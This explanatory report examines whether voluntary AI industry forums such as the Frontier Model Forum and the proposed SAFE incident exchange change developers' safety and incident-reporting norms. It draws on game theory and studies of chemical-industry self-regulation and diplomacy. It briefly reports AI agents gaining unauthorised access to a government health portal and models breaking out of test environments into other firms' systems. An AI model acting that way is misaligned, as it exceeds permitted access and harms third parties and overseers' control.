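# When industry forums change the safety and incident norms of AI developers

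## What are industry forums for AI safety, and what counts as changing a norm?

An industry forum for AI safety is a standing body that competing AI companies join voluntarily to discuss, agree on or oversee safety practices. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers formed similar bodies decades earlier, and most of the evidence on how such bodies work comes from those industries.

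A forum's mandate is the subjects and tasks its members give it. Its decision rule is how many of them must agree before it adopts anything. Its authority is what it may do to a member, which can range from asking questions, through inspecting, rating and publishing, to fining or expelling the member. The Frontier Model Forum has a mandate to run channels for sharing safety information. It takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

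It is hard to tell whether an industry forum changes what its members do or only writes down what they would have done anyway. One proposed rule shows the difficulty. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, opened for comment a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would learn in confidence from one another's AI security failures. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the purpose as shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that, under the draft, a member would send the exchange a first confidential report of an incident within four business days.

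### Norms and incident norms

A norm is a shared expectation of how a firm in the industry ought to act. Observers can identify a norm by looking at both what firms do and how they react when one of them acts differently. If every developer happened to report incidents within four days because its lawyers worked quickly, and nobody would mind if one of them took a month, that would be a habit rather than a norm. A written deadline is also not a norm if every firm misses it and nobody complains.

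A case from 2026 shows a government reacting to late notice of an incident. In June an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own across computer systems) gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, by e-mail to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice, and that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, conceded the company should have been much faster. So the government expected quicker notice, and OpenAI accepted that the expectation was fair. But evidence of a norm among developers would be a rival developer, rather than a government, treating the delay as a lapse.

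An incident norm is a norm about detecting, reporting, investigating or learning from failures. It can also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. It helps to divide "incident reporting" into five acts, because a firm can be good at one and poor at the next.

Detection comes first, and the others depend on it. If a deadline of four business days starts at discovery, a developer that never searches its logs can't miss it, because it has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Australian breach only in a retrospective review of 50 petabytes of data, after a separate incident in July. Under a deadline that starts at discovery, the weeks between June and August would not have counted against OpenAI, but the time after discovery would have. Even if it found the breach on the last day of August, the four business days ran out on 4 September. Lehane described a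 still later starting point, when the company is confident about what it has identified. A four-day deadline doesn't mean much until firms agree which of these moments starts it.

The second act is telling those affected. Under SAFE's draft, members would do this as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reported a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

Telling authorities carries different risks for the firm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for formal, one-way notice to a government body, usually required by law or regulation. By that definition, a report to SAFE would not be an incident report, because government agencies would take part in the exchange only as observers without control.

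The fourth act is telling competitors. A developer can perform the other acts without doing this, even when many systems share the same weakness. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, note that outside researchers who find a flaw often tell one AI developer but not the other firms it affects. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. Incidents are not a separate category, so a member would share one only so far as it revealed a vulnerability, threat or capability of concern. The four-day rule belongs mainly under this fourth act, although it informs competitors indirectly. The report goes to the exchange, whose analysts look for recurring failures,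 and competitors receive the lessons.

The fifth act is investigating and correcting. SAFE's members would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, and its permissions and credentials. They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that require a finished analysis of causes produce unreliable reports. A four-day report avoids this problem only if readers expect nothing more than notice that an incident happened.

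Even with the act settled, a deadline leaves a great deal open. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts reporting systems by seven features:

- the policy goal;
- who sends and who receives reports;
- the type of incident;
- how far the risk has to have materialised;
- how anyone enforces the duty;
- whether reporters stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

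Two firms could both report within four business days but report quite different events. SAFE's draft covers cases in which an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it should not. It also covers certain near misses. A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation would not excuse a failure to report. The Frontier Model Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing because it believes broad duties discourage early warnings.

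### Four levels of change

"The industry has adopted a four-day rule" could describe any of the following, and they differ a great deal in what they cost.

1. A firm signs a text. Its name stands under a document that contains the rule, and nothing inside the company need be different the next morning.
2. It writes a policy. An internal document defines an incident, says when the four days begin, and names the person who sends the report.
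3. It changes routine practice. Engineers who see an agent in the wrong system know whom to call, and reports usually arrive on time, including reports of events that no outsider would have discovered.
4. It keeps to the rule when that costs money or a launch date. The fourth business day falls just before a product release, or in the middle of a funding round, and the report goes out anyway.

A norm in the full sense requires the third level and at least some instances of the fourth. If firms follow a rule only when it doesn't hurt them, it is hard to tell whether they are following the rule or doing what is convenient. Following SAFE's rule would sometimes carry legal risk. Axios reported that the draft has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect a company that volunteers damaging details about itself.

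Firms need not move through the levels in order. A developer can report promptly for years without having signed anything, or sign and do nothing more. Some levels are also easier to observe than others. Anyone can read a list of signatories, and some companies publish their policies. Routine practice mostly shows up in confidential reports, which outsiders cannot count. The costly cases are even harder to see, because a company that quietly moved a launch has little reason to explain why. Public evidence therefore mostly concerns the first two levels, where it is least useful. The Frontier Model Forum writes that its first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements across member firms. This is a claim about the third level, and readers outside the membership cannot check it.

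### Why cause is hard to show

Even if SAFE's members adopt the rule and are reporting most incidents on time a year later, the exchange might not be the cause.

Members may have differed from non-members before anyone joined, which is called a selection effect. Cisco and CrowdStrike, which helped write the draft, sell computer security. Firms in that industry already share intelligence about attacks, and the alliance behind SAFE is counting on that culture to bring companies in. Such firms would probably report early under any arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, were not members when the draft appeared. Comparing members with non-members would therefore largely mean comparing security vendors with AI laboratories.

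Selection can also run the other way, through adverse selection, in which poor performers join a programme to improve their reputations. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test frontier models before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes him as expecting developers to value the "frontier" label as a mark of prestige. Offering prestige is a sensible way to recruit members, but it also attracts the firms whose reputations most need help. A forum full of such firms will look useless even if it improves every one of them. Without records from before the firms joined, nobody can tell which way the bias runs.

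AI developers face other pressures at the same time. In the months after SAFE's draft appeared, Singapore and other countries asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. Three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of models, which include notifying the government, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. Journalists were covering each breach, customers can write notice periods into contracts, and staff can object or leave. In October OpenAI, which was not a member of the alliance, responded to a government by promising to alert Singaporean organisations as soon as it was confident that an incident had affected them, though it named no deadline. If OpenAI had been a member, the promise would probably have been credited to SAFE.

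The forum and the better conduct may share a cause. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, attributed the alliance's origin to talk of new laws in the White House and the legislature, and said that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of that conversation, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). If fear of legislation leads companies both to found a forum and to report faster, the two will appear together whether or not the forum does anything. The forum might still matter as the place where companies turned a general fear into a specific deadline, but the timing alone would not prove it.

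Two kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations. One is a comparison of members with non-members, before and after the rule. Write $M$ for the share of incidents that members report within four business days and $N$ for the same share among non-members. The estimate of the forum's effect is then

$$(M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}}).$$

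Suppose the share of incidents that members report rises from 30 to 80 per cent, while the share that non-members report rises from 20 to 55. Members improved by 50 points and non-members by 35, so the forum's estimated effect is 15 points. Subtracting the non-members' improvement removes fixed differences between the groups and any pressure that affects both equally. This assumes that the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the forum, which is doubtful when a government has singled out one company. If non-members copy the forum's rule, the estimate will be too low, because the improvement that the forum inspired in them is subtracted. Calculating the shares also requires an honest count of all incidents, including those that firms detected but never reported.

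Comparing forum members with non-members is difficult for frontier developers because there are so few of them. In July 2026, TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier laboratory outside the Frontier Model Forum, which would leave a control group of one. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek could enlarge that group, but they work under different laws and receive different press coverage.

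The other kind of evidence is a case in which the forum's demand ran against a firm's interest. In the ideal case, a developer finds a breach days before a launch, in a country where no law requires notice, and no journalist or customer knows about it. The developer had argued against the forum's four-day rule and lost. It still reports on time, the launch slips, and staff cite the rule as the reason in internal messages from that week. Selection cannot easily explain this, because the firm did not want the rule, nor can outside pressure, because there was none. One such case would show that a forum can change conduct, though not how often it does. Cases that lack some of these features are still useful, but the evidence is weaker the more features are missing.

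### The AI bodies and texts

Six names recur in discussions of voluntary AI safety governance, but not all are strictly forums. The 2024 Seoul commitments, the White House Accord and the Dumfries House Principles are texts that companies can support without joining a standing body. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the Dumfries House text is not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026) calls it voluntary.

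The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a self-regulatory body, one that an industry runs or funds to set rules for its own members. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The name appears in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokers under government oversight.

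| Name | Date | Who takes part | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Run confidential sharing of safety information among members |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Nothing by itself; signatories promise to publish policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards |
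| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Draft of 4 August 2026 | Proposed by an alliance of over 100 organisations; Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members in October, by Tech.eu's account | If adopted: receive confidential reports, analyse them, recommend controls |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned; in the press from September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Not yet in operation; FINRA is the model |
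| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US administration's term for AI) | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump | No legal force; signatories promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among others | Nothing by itself; ten voluntary principles |

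## Why do competing firms want a common safety norm, and why do they break it?

A developer that follows SAFE's four-day rule takes on the embarrassment and legal risk, while its competitors get most of the lessons. Many safety measures similarly burden the firm that adopts them while benefiting the whole industry. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule for everybody and still have a reason to break it. An example with invented numbers shows how strong that reason is and what could outweigh it.

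### Six firms and one safety control

Suppose six firms sell the same kind of product. Each can install a safety control that costs $10 million a year and cuts the firm's yearly chance of a major incident from 5 to 2 per cent. An incident costs the firm that has it $200 million in repairs, lawsuits and lost business. It also costs each of the five rivals $60 million, because customers and legislators become wary of the whole industry.

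For a firm deciding alone, the control saves 3 per cent of 200, which is 6 a year on average. It costs 10, so the firm would be 4 worse off. Every firm makes the same calculation, so none adopts the control.

But each firm's control also saves every rival 3 per cent of 60, or 1.8 a year. If all six firms install it, each gains 6 from its own control and 9 from its five rivals' controls. Each then gains 15 for a cost of 10, a net gain of 5, so all six would rather have a common norm than none. A firm does even better if it free-rides, meaning that it skips the control while the other five install it, because it still gains 9 and pays nothing.

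The table gives each firm's yearly gain compared with a year in which nobody has the control.

| Firms with the control | Net gain to each firm that has it | Gain to each firm without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | – |

However many rivals comply, a firm that drops the control saves 10 and gives up 6, so it always gains 4 in that year.

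In the example, a forum can make a difference only when the control costs a firm more than it saves that firm (6 a year) and less than it saves the industry (15). If the control cost 20, firms would reject it even as a group. If an incident cost the firm itself 400, the control would save it 12 a year, and every firm would install it even without a forum.

Not every firm has to take part. Four firms that install the control gain 1.4 each, even though the two outsiders gain 7.2. Three firms would lose by continuing alone, so if one of the four leaves, the other three have reason to stop too, and the firm that left gains nothing instead of 1.4. But a firm leaving a group of six can expect the other five to continue. A firm therefore has most reason to stay in a forum when it believes the forum would collapse without it.

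### What stops a firm from cheating

One answer is inspection with penalties. Let $p$ be the chance in any year that inspectors catch a firm that has skipped the control, and $F$ the penalty. Cheating gains the firm 4 and costs it $pF$ on average, so it complies if

$$pF \geq 4.$$

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of 8 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be 40, which is four times the cost of the control. Full compliance is worth only 5 a year to each firm, so if inspection costs each firm more than that, they would rather have no norm.

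A member of a voluntary forum can also resign to avoid a penalty of 40. If the other five carry on, the firm still gets its 9 from outside. The forum therefore can't impose a penalty larger than what the firm would lose by leaving, such as a customer or insurer that requires membership.

Firms may also keep one another in line without penalties, by refusing to cooperate any further with an industry in which somebody cheats. Suppose that cheating comes to light after $k$ years and that all six firms then abandon the control for good. Let $d$ be the weight a firm gives next year against this one, so that a gain of 1 next year counts as $d$ today. Complying for ever is worth

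$$5 + 5d + 5d^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-d}.$$

A cheat earns 9 in each of the $k$ years before discovery and nothing afterwards, which is worth

$$9 + 9d + \dots + 9d^{k-1} = \frac{9(1-d^k)}{1-d}.$$

Complying is at least as good as cheating if $5 \geq 9(1-d^k)$, or

$$d^k \geq \frac{4}{9}.$$

If rivals discover cheating after one year, a firm complies as long as it values next year at least 44 per cent as much as this year, which even quite impatient firms would do. The threshold rises to 76 per cent if discovery takes three years and 85 per cent if it takes five.

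A short planning horizon means a low $d$. Investors may want results this year, or managers may doubt that the present set of competitors will last. If managers see a one-in-three chance each year that a rival will pull so far ahead that the arrangement no longer matters, their $d$ can be at most two-thirds, however patient they are. At two-thirds, they would just about comply if cheating were discovered after two years, since two-thirds squared is exactly 4/9, and they would cheat if discovery took three. AI developers who expect the next few models to decide the market are in much the same position. A known end date is worse, because firms have nothing to lose by cheating in the last year, so all of them will. The threat to stop cooperating then can't deter cheating in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

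The other variable, the delay $k$, depends on how firms learn about cheating. Waiting for incidents is a poor method because a firm without the control has an incident only once in 20 years on average, and firms that comply have incidents too. With six compliant firms, the chance of at least one incident in a given year is $1 - 0.98^6$, or about 11 per cent. If the firms stopped cooperating at the first incident, cooperation would last about nine years on average even if nobody ever cheated. They need to know whether the control was in place when the incident happened, which they can learn through a norm of investigating incidents and sharing the findings. However, a firm that has skipped the control has a reason not to report its incidents.

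### Shared reputation

The argument so far depends on each rival losing 60 when a firm has an incident. Earlier research cited in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found such losses among carmakers, even though a firm might gain customers when a competitor fails. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. The paper gives two reasons why firms share a reputation: outsiders often can't tell careful firms from careless ones, and governments often treat an industry as a unit. The US government, for instance, could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. The head of the nuclear operators' safety body likewise described each operator as a hostage of every other.

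Barnett and King measured this spillover in the US chemical industry. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later the industry's American trade association began Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach, which it made a condition of membership from 1990. Barnett and King searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal as too extreme. They tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each accident, and subtracted the movement they would have expected from the overall stock market.

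Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average drop was about 1.1 per cent, and after the programme began it was negligible. Over the whole 21 years, an accident lowered the share price of the firm that had it by about 1.4 per cent on average.

If the example's spillover of 60 is the figure after a crisis, the same proportions would put it at about 16 before the crisis. At 16, a control in all six firms would save each firm only 8.4 a year, less than the 10 it costs, so the firms would have no common interest in it. A crisis can therefore make firms want a norm that none of them wanted before. But a firm would save the same 4 a year by skipping the control before and after the crisis.

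Barnett and King found no significant effect of the time since Bhopal, which is some evidence that the spillover didn't shrink simply because investors forgot the disaster. Better evidence that Responsible Care shrank it comes from comparing accidents at member firms with accidents elsewhere. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. That extra loss disappeared once the programme existed, even after Barnett and King allowed for differences between years. This comparison has the same form as the before-and-after estimate in the previous section, and it deserves more trust than the three averages. The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least reliable, because only about 4 per cent of the observations come from that period.

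The spillover can shrink without plants becoming safer. Earlier studies had found that members did not cut pollution faster than other firms. Barnett and King suggest that outreach reduced the spillover, because companies gave plant tours and told their neighbours about the risks, which made a later accident less of a shock. This is an inference, since they did not measure the outreach itself.

If they are right, shared reputation is an unreliable source of safety, because firms can reassure the public instead of agreeing on a safety measure they would otherwise have needed. Suppose the six firms in the example run a joint publicity campaign that cuts the spillover from 60 to 20. The chance of an incident is still 5 per cent, but a control in every firm would now save each firm only 9 a year at a cost of 10, so even as a group they would no longer want it.

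Members of Responsible Care were also no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members. They paid for the programme, and the whole industry benefited. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names free-riding, adverse selection and moral hazard (taking less care because others bear part of the loss) as obstacles to self-regulation when one firm's failure harms the whole industry. Many chemical firms joined anyway. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), Lenox used ten years of data on chemical companies to test whether firms join for a benefit that only members receive or to sustain an institution that helps everybody. The data fitted the second explanation. The four firms in the example would behave the same way, each staying because the arrangement would fail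 without it. Barnett and King mention another possibility, that large chemical companies put pressure on their smaller suppliers, but they note that the evidence for this is only anecdotal.

### The threat of regulation

Firms may also want a common norm because they fear a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that citizens bear the cost of organising and campaigning for a law. Suppose a strict law would be worth 30 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 12. If firms do nothing, the public gains 18 from the campaign, so it will probably go ahead. If firms voluntarily adopt measures worth 20, the law would add only 10, and nobody would spend 12 to get it. Any measures worth more than 18 would prevent the law. If the campaign cost 25, measures worth just over 5 would be enough. Firms therefore offer more restraint when their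 critics could more easily get a law passed.

Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on toxic chemical releases. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. The measure isn't perfect, because conservationists are also customers, neighbours and employees, and firms may have been responding to them in those roles.

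Fear of a law doesn't remove free-riding. A law binding the whole industry would hurt every firm, so in the example it adds to the shared loss of 60 but leaves the temptation to cheat at 4. Each firm would still prefer that its rivals calm the legislators. The temptation shrinks only if the government threatens the individual firm that fails to comply.

A self-regulatory body that inspects and fines its members could deal with free-riding if the members want thorough inspections. In the six-firm example they do, because a firm that cheats hurts the other members. When cheating hurts customers or the public instead, members may prefer infrequent inspections.

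*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) explains and tests a model of this problem by Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty (2005). In the model, an agent such as a broker invests money for a client. The client can't see how well the investment did, so the agent can report a poor result and keep the difference. To keep the agent honest, either a regulator can investigate poor results and punish lies, or the client can promise a success fee so large that lying isn't worthwhile. Clients would prefer investigation because it costs them less. But a self-regulator that serves its members will investigate rarely, which forces clients to pay the large fees. The members then earn close to monopoly profits, although they compete with one another. The self-regulator will still investigate sometimes, because very high fees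 would drive too many clients away.

The threat of government intervention changes the self-regulator's best choice. In the main version that Van Koten and Ortmann tested, an investigation costs the self-regulator 10 and the government 40, because the government knows less about the industry. Without the threat of intervention, the self-regulator would investigate 32 per cent of poor results, and members would earn 17 points and clients 7. But a government that looks after clients would respond by adding its own investigations. Members would then earn only 10 points and clients 9, partly because clients pay for the expensive government investigations and some clients leave. If the self-regulator instead investigates 67 per cent of poor results, members earn 11 points and clients 13, and the government has no reason to investigate because it can't make clients better off. Members therefore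 do better under the stricter regime than they would if the government stepped in.

Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play this game and variants of it over ten rounds, half as self-regulators and half as governments. By the last rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of pairs made the choices the model predicts, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random choices. The players acting as governments nearly always chose rationally by the end. Those acting as self-regulators made more mistakes because they had to work out in advance how the government would react. This is decent evidence that people respond to a threat of intervention when they can see what they would lose. But the players were given the payoffs, so the experiment can't show that real industries face similar ones.

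The model also assumes that the self-regulator sticks to its chosen investigation rate. A real one could promise to investigate 67 per cent of cases, wait for the government to lose interest, and then investigate fewer. Van Koten (2021), in *Self-regulation and governmental oversight*, concludes that when a self-regulator can't commit itself, the government may have to oversee both the members and the self-regulator. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, already oversees both brokers and their self-regulator, FINRA.

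### Can a forum founded to prevent a law still improve safety?

If firms set up a forum to avoid regulation, critics can reasonably expect it to do only what is needed to avoid it. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* concedes that some programmes look like mere public relations, meant to reduce criticism or the threat of government rules. Nvidia wants to get ahead of new laws, so the alliance behind SAFE is open to the same suspicion.

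Experimental evidence suggests that such a strategy can work. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Full membership, the best remedy for free-riding, therefore also does the most to weaken demand for a law. A forum's investigations can also weaken pressure from customers. In the model in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), a self-regulator's investigations can displace the penalties that clients would otherwise impose through an agent's reputation, which leaves agents better off and clients worse off.

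A selfish motive can still produce real restraint. In the campaign example, firms had to provide measures worth at least 18 to prevent the law, and the public would also have had 18 left after paying for the campaign, so people lost nothing when the law didn't pass. Voluntary measures should be compared with the law that would actually have passed, which may be weak or may not exist. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary agreements, weak as they are, when political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible. Andrew King, who co-wrote the chemical study, argues more broadly in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that large firms operate across borders and can set rules where no government can.

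This reply is convincing only if outsiders can judge what the firms are doing. When people overestimate a voluntary programme, firms can prevent a law worth 30 with measures worth 5 that look like 20. The threat of government action also has to continue after the forum is founded. In the 2005 model, members accept investigation of 67 per cent of cases only because the government would otherwise step in, and without that threat they would go back to 32 per cent. If a forum's members persuade legislators to drop the subject permanently, they lose one of their main reasons to keep checking on one another.

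## How does discussion in a forum change what a firm does?

Members of a forum spend most of their time talking, which can change what a firm's managers believe but not what the firm gains by cheating. In the six-firm example, a firm that skips the safety control comes out 4 ahead each year, whatever is said at the meeting. But if a rival's account of its own breach convinced the firm's managers that an incident would cost them twice as much as they had assumed, they would install the control even without a norm. Talk can also make managers care more about what other developers think of them.

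Most research on these effects comes from the study of diplomacy. Johnston's *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001) focuses on persuasion and social influence, and his later book, *Social States* (2008), adds mimicking. Scholars built this theory to explain how governments and their diplomats behave, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

### Persuasion, social influence and emulation

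Suppose a developer that used to report incidents late starts to meet SAFE's four-day deadline. Persuasion explains the change if its staff heard the arguments for early reporting and now believe them. In *Why Comply?*, Checkel (2001) counts this as persuasion only if the listener had some freedom to disagree, and distinguishes it from manipulation, such as the kind political leaders practise on mass audiences. If staff believe in early reporting, they should want to continue even if the forum closes, because they still have their reasons.

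Under social influence, the managers may still think the deadline pointless, but they want other developers to think well of them. Johnston (2003), in *Socialization in International Institutions*, describes this as a calculation about status and image. Social influence works only if the actor identifies with the group whose approval is at stake. A frontier developer may care a good deal about what other AI laboratories think of it and very little about what a printer manufacturer thinks. The firm would be expected to report incidents promptly when its peers are likely to hear about them, and more slowly when they are not.

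Emulation takes less thought. The managers need a reporting policy and copy a leading rival's to save work. Checkel expects people who have only copied a practice to give few reasons for it when asked. A copied policy may also contain details that make sense only at the firm that wrote it.

In bargaining, by contrast, the developer agrees to the deadline because it gets something in return, perhaps a promise that the forum will drop a rule on publishing reports. Its managers want the same things as before. People who argue in earnest have to accept that they may be wrong, while people who bargain only have to decide what to trade. Risse (2004), in *Global Governance and Communicative Action*, sees arguing as a form of "soft steering" in which participants can judge together whether a proposed standard is valid. Social influence is closer to bargaining than to persuasion in this respect, because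 the firm is still weighing what it would gain and lose, and the gain is approval.

| Route | The reason managers would give in private | What would end the compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Early reports prevent harm | A better argument on the other side |
| Social influence | Other laboratories would think less of us | Peers stop watching or stop caring |
| Emulation | The leading firm does it | The leading firm changes its policy |
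| Bargaining | We got something for it | The other side stops paying |

All four produce the same punctual reports as long as conditions don't change. A vote in a meeting doesn't distinguish between them either. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) point out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that in some psychology experiments, people made plainly wrong statements rather than disagree with their group.

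### Why early adopters matter most

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that different routes matter at different times. A norm begins when a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade others. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince military commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Once enough states have accepted a norm, others quickly adopt it because they want to belong, look legitimate or be well regarded. Eventually people follow the norm out of habit and stop discussing it.

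Women's suffrage fits this pattern. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty countries to adopt it, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Until 1930, no country had adopted it without strong pressure from a suffrage movement at home, but after that countries did so even without that pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this acceleration rarely starts before a third of states have accepted a norm, though they say nobody has explained why. That threshold is of little use for frontier developers, since a third of six firms is two. Their point that some states are critical to a norm's success is more useful. Support for a ban on land mines from France and Britain, which both produced them, may have helped bring in many other countries, whereas support from a country that neither made nor used mines contributed little. Similarly, a rule on reporting incidents with AI agents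 needs support from the developers whose agents have the most access to other people's systems.

If the pattern holds for firms, the best evidence of persuasion will come from the first firms to adopt a norm. A developer that adopts it after all its rivals may simply not want to be the exception.

### When do arguments persuade?

Checkel proposed five conditions that make persuasion more likely:

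- the problem is new, or a crisis or policy failure has made people uncertain about it;
- the listener has few settled beliefs that conflict with the message;
- the speaker is a respected member of a group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong;
- the speaker reasons with the listener instead of lecturing or making demands;
- the conversation is private and away from political pressure.

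A confidential meeting of AI safety researchers could satisfy most of these conditions. Agents that break out of test environments are a fairly new problem, and researchers at different companies often respect one another's work. The second condition is more doubtful, because people who have spent years on AI safety tend to have firm opinions about it.

Checkel drew these conditions from research on persuasion in social psychology and communications. He then tested them on the cases of Ukraine and Germany in the 1990s, when the Council of Europe, an international human-rights organisation, was promoting more inclusive rules on citizenship and minorities. Petro Chaliy, who headed the Ukrainian president's citizenship department, was a former academic new to the job. Ukraine had only recently become independent, and its officials were still working out what it meant to be Ukrainian. From 1993,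 a government commission discussed the issues in private for two years, advised by Council staff who argued their case calmly. Ukraine adopted one of the more liberal systems of minority rights in the former Soviet area.

German officials had much more experience, and their country's citizenship law dated from 1913. Churches, trade unions and citizens' groups campaigned for change, and Checkel concludes that pressure and political calculation mattered more than persuasion in Germany.

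To find out why officials complied, Checkel interviewed 85 people involved in these debates, some of them twice. He asked those who had taken part in small meetings to rank coercion, bargaining, emulation and persuasion as descriptions of what happened. In the Ukrainian case, most chose persuasion. Chaliy gave much the same account in his own articles and reports, which makes it less likely that he invented a story for the interviewer. But an official who was partly responding to pressure may prefer to say everywhere that good arguments convinced him, and comparing his statements would not reveal this.

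The comparison also can't show which of the five conditions matters, because several differed between the two countries. Checkel calls his cases plausibility probes rather than rigorous tests. He also says that persuasion can have bad results, and compares some of it to groupthink. For example, researchers in a forum could persuade one another that near misses aren't worth recording.

### Chinese officials in security forums

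Johnston tested the theory on China, which was new to many international institutions. *Social States* examines the attitudes of Chinese diplomats who worked on arms control between 1980 and 2000, including in the Conference on Disarmament and on the treaty to ban nuclear tests.

Johnston also studied China's part in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum organised around the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Of these bodies, it is the most like an AI industry forum. It had little formal power, and its members worked by consensus and hoped that regular discussion would create habits of cooperation. In a 2003 chapter, Johnston tested whether persuasion helps to explain how China's approach to the forum changed.

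The change in China's behavior is fairly clear. According to Goldstein (2003), in *An Emerging China's Emerging Grand Strategy*, China was cautious when it first took part in the forum in 1994. In March 1997 it hosted one of the forum's meetings on building military confidence, and that September its leader put new emphasis on diplomacy with several countries at once. The reasons for the change are harder to establish. Johnston acknowledges that observers can't see preferences directly, and that a cooperative speech or action may be a tactic.

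Johnston uses mimicking, social influence and persuasion to explain why states sometimes cooperate when it doesn't serve their material power. Goldstein's sources suggest other motives. Masashi Nishihara, of Japan's Defense University, thought China had decided it could pursue its interests better from inside the forum. Chinese officials also used a 1996 treaty with Russia and three Central Asian countries to rebut claims that China was a threat. Influential Chinese foreign-policy experts had come to see such diplomacy as something great powers do.

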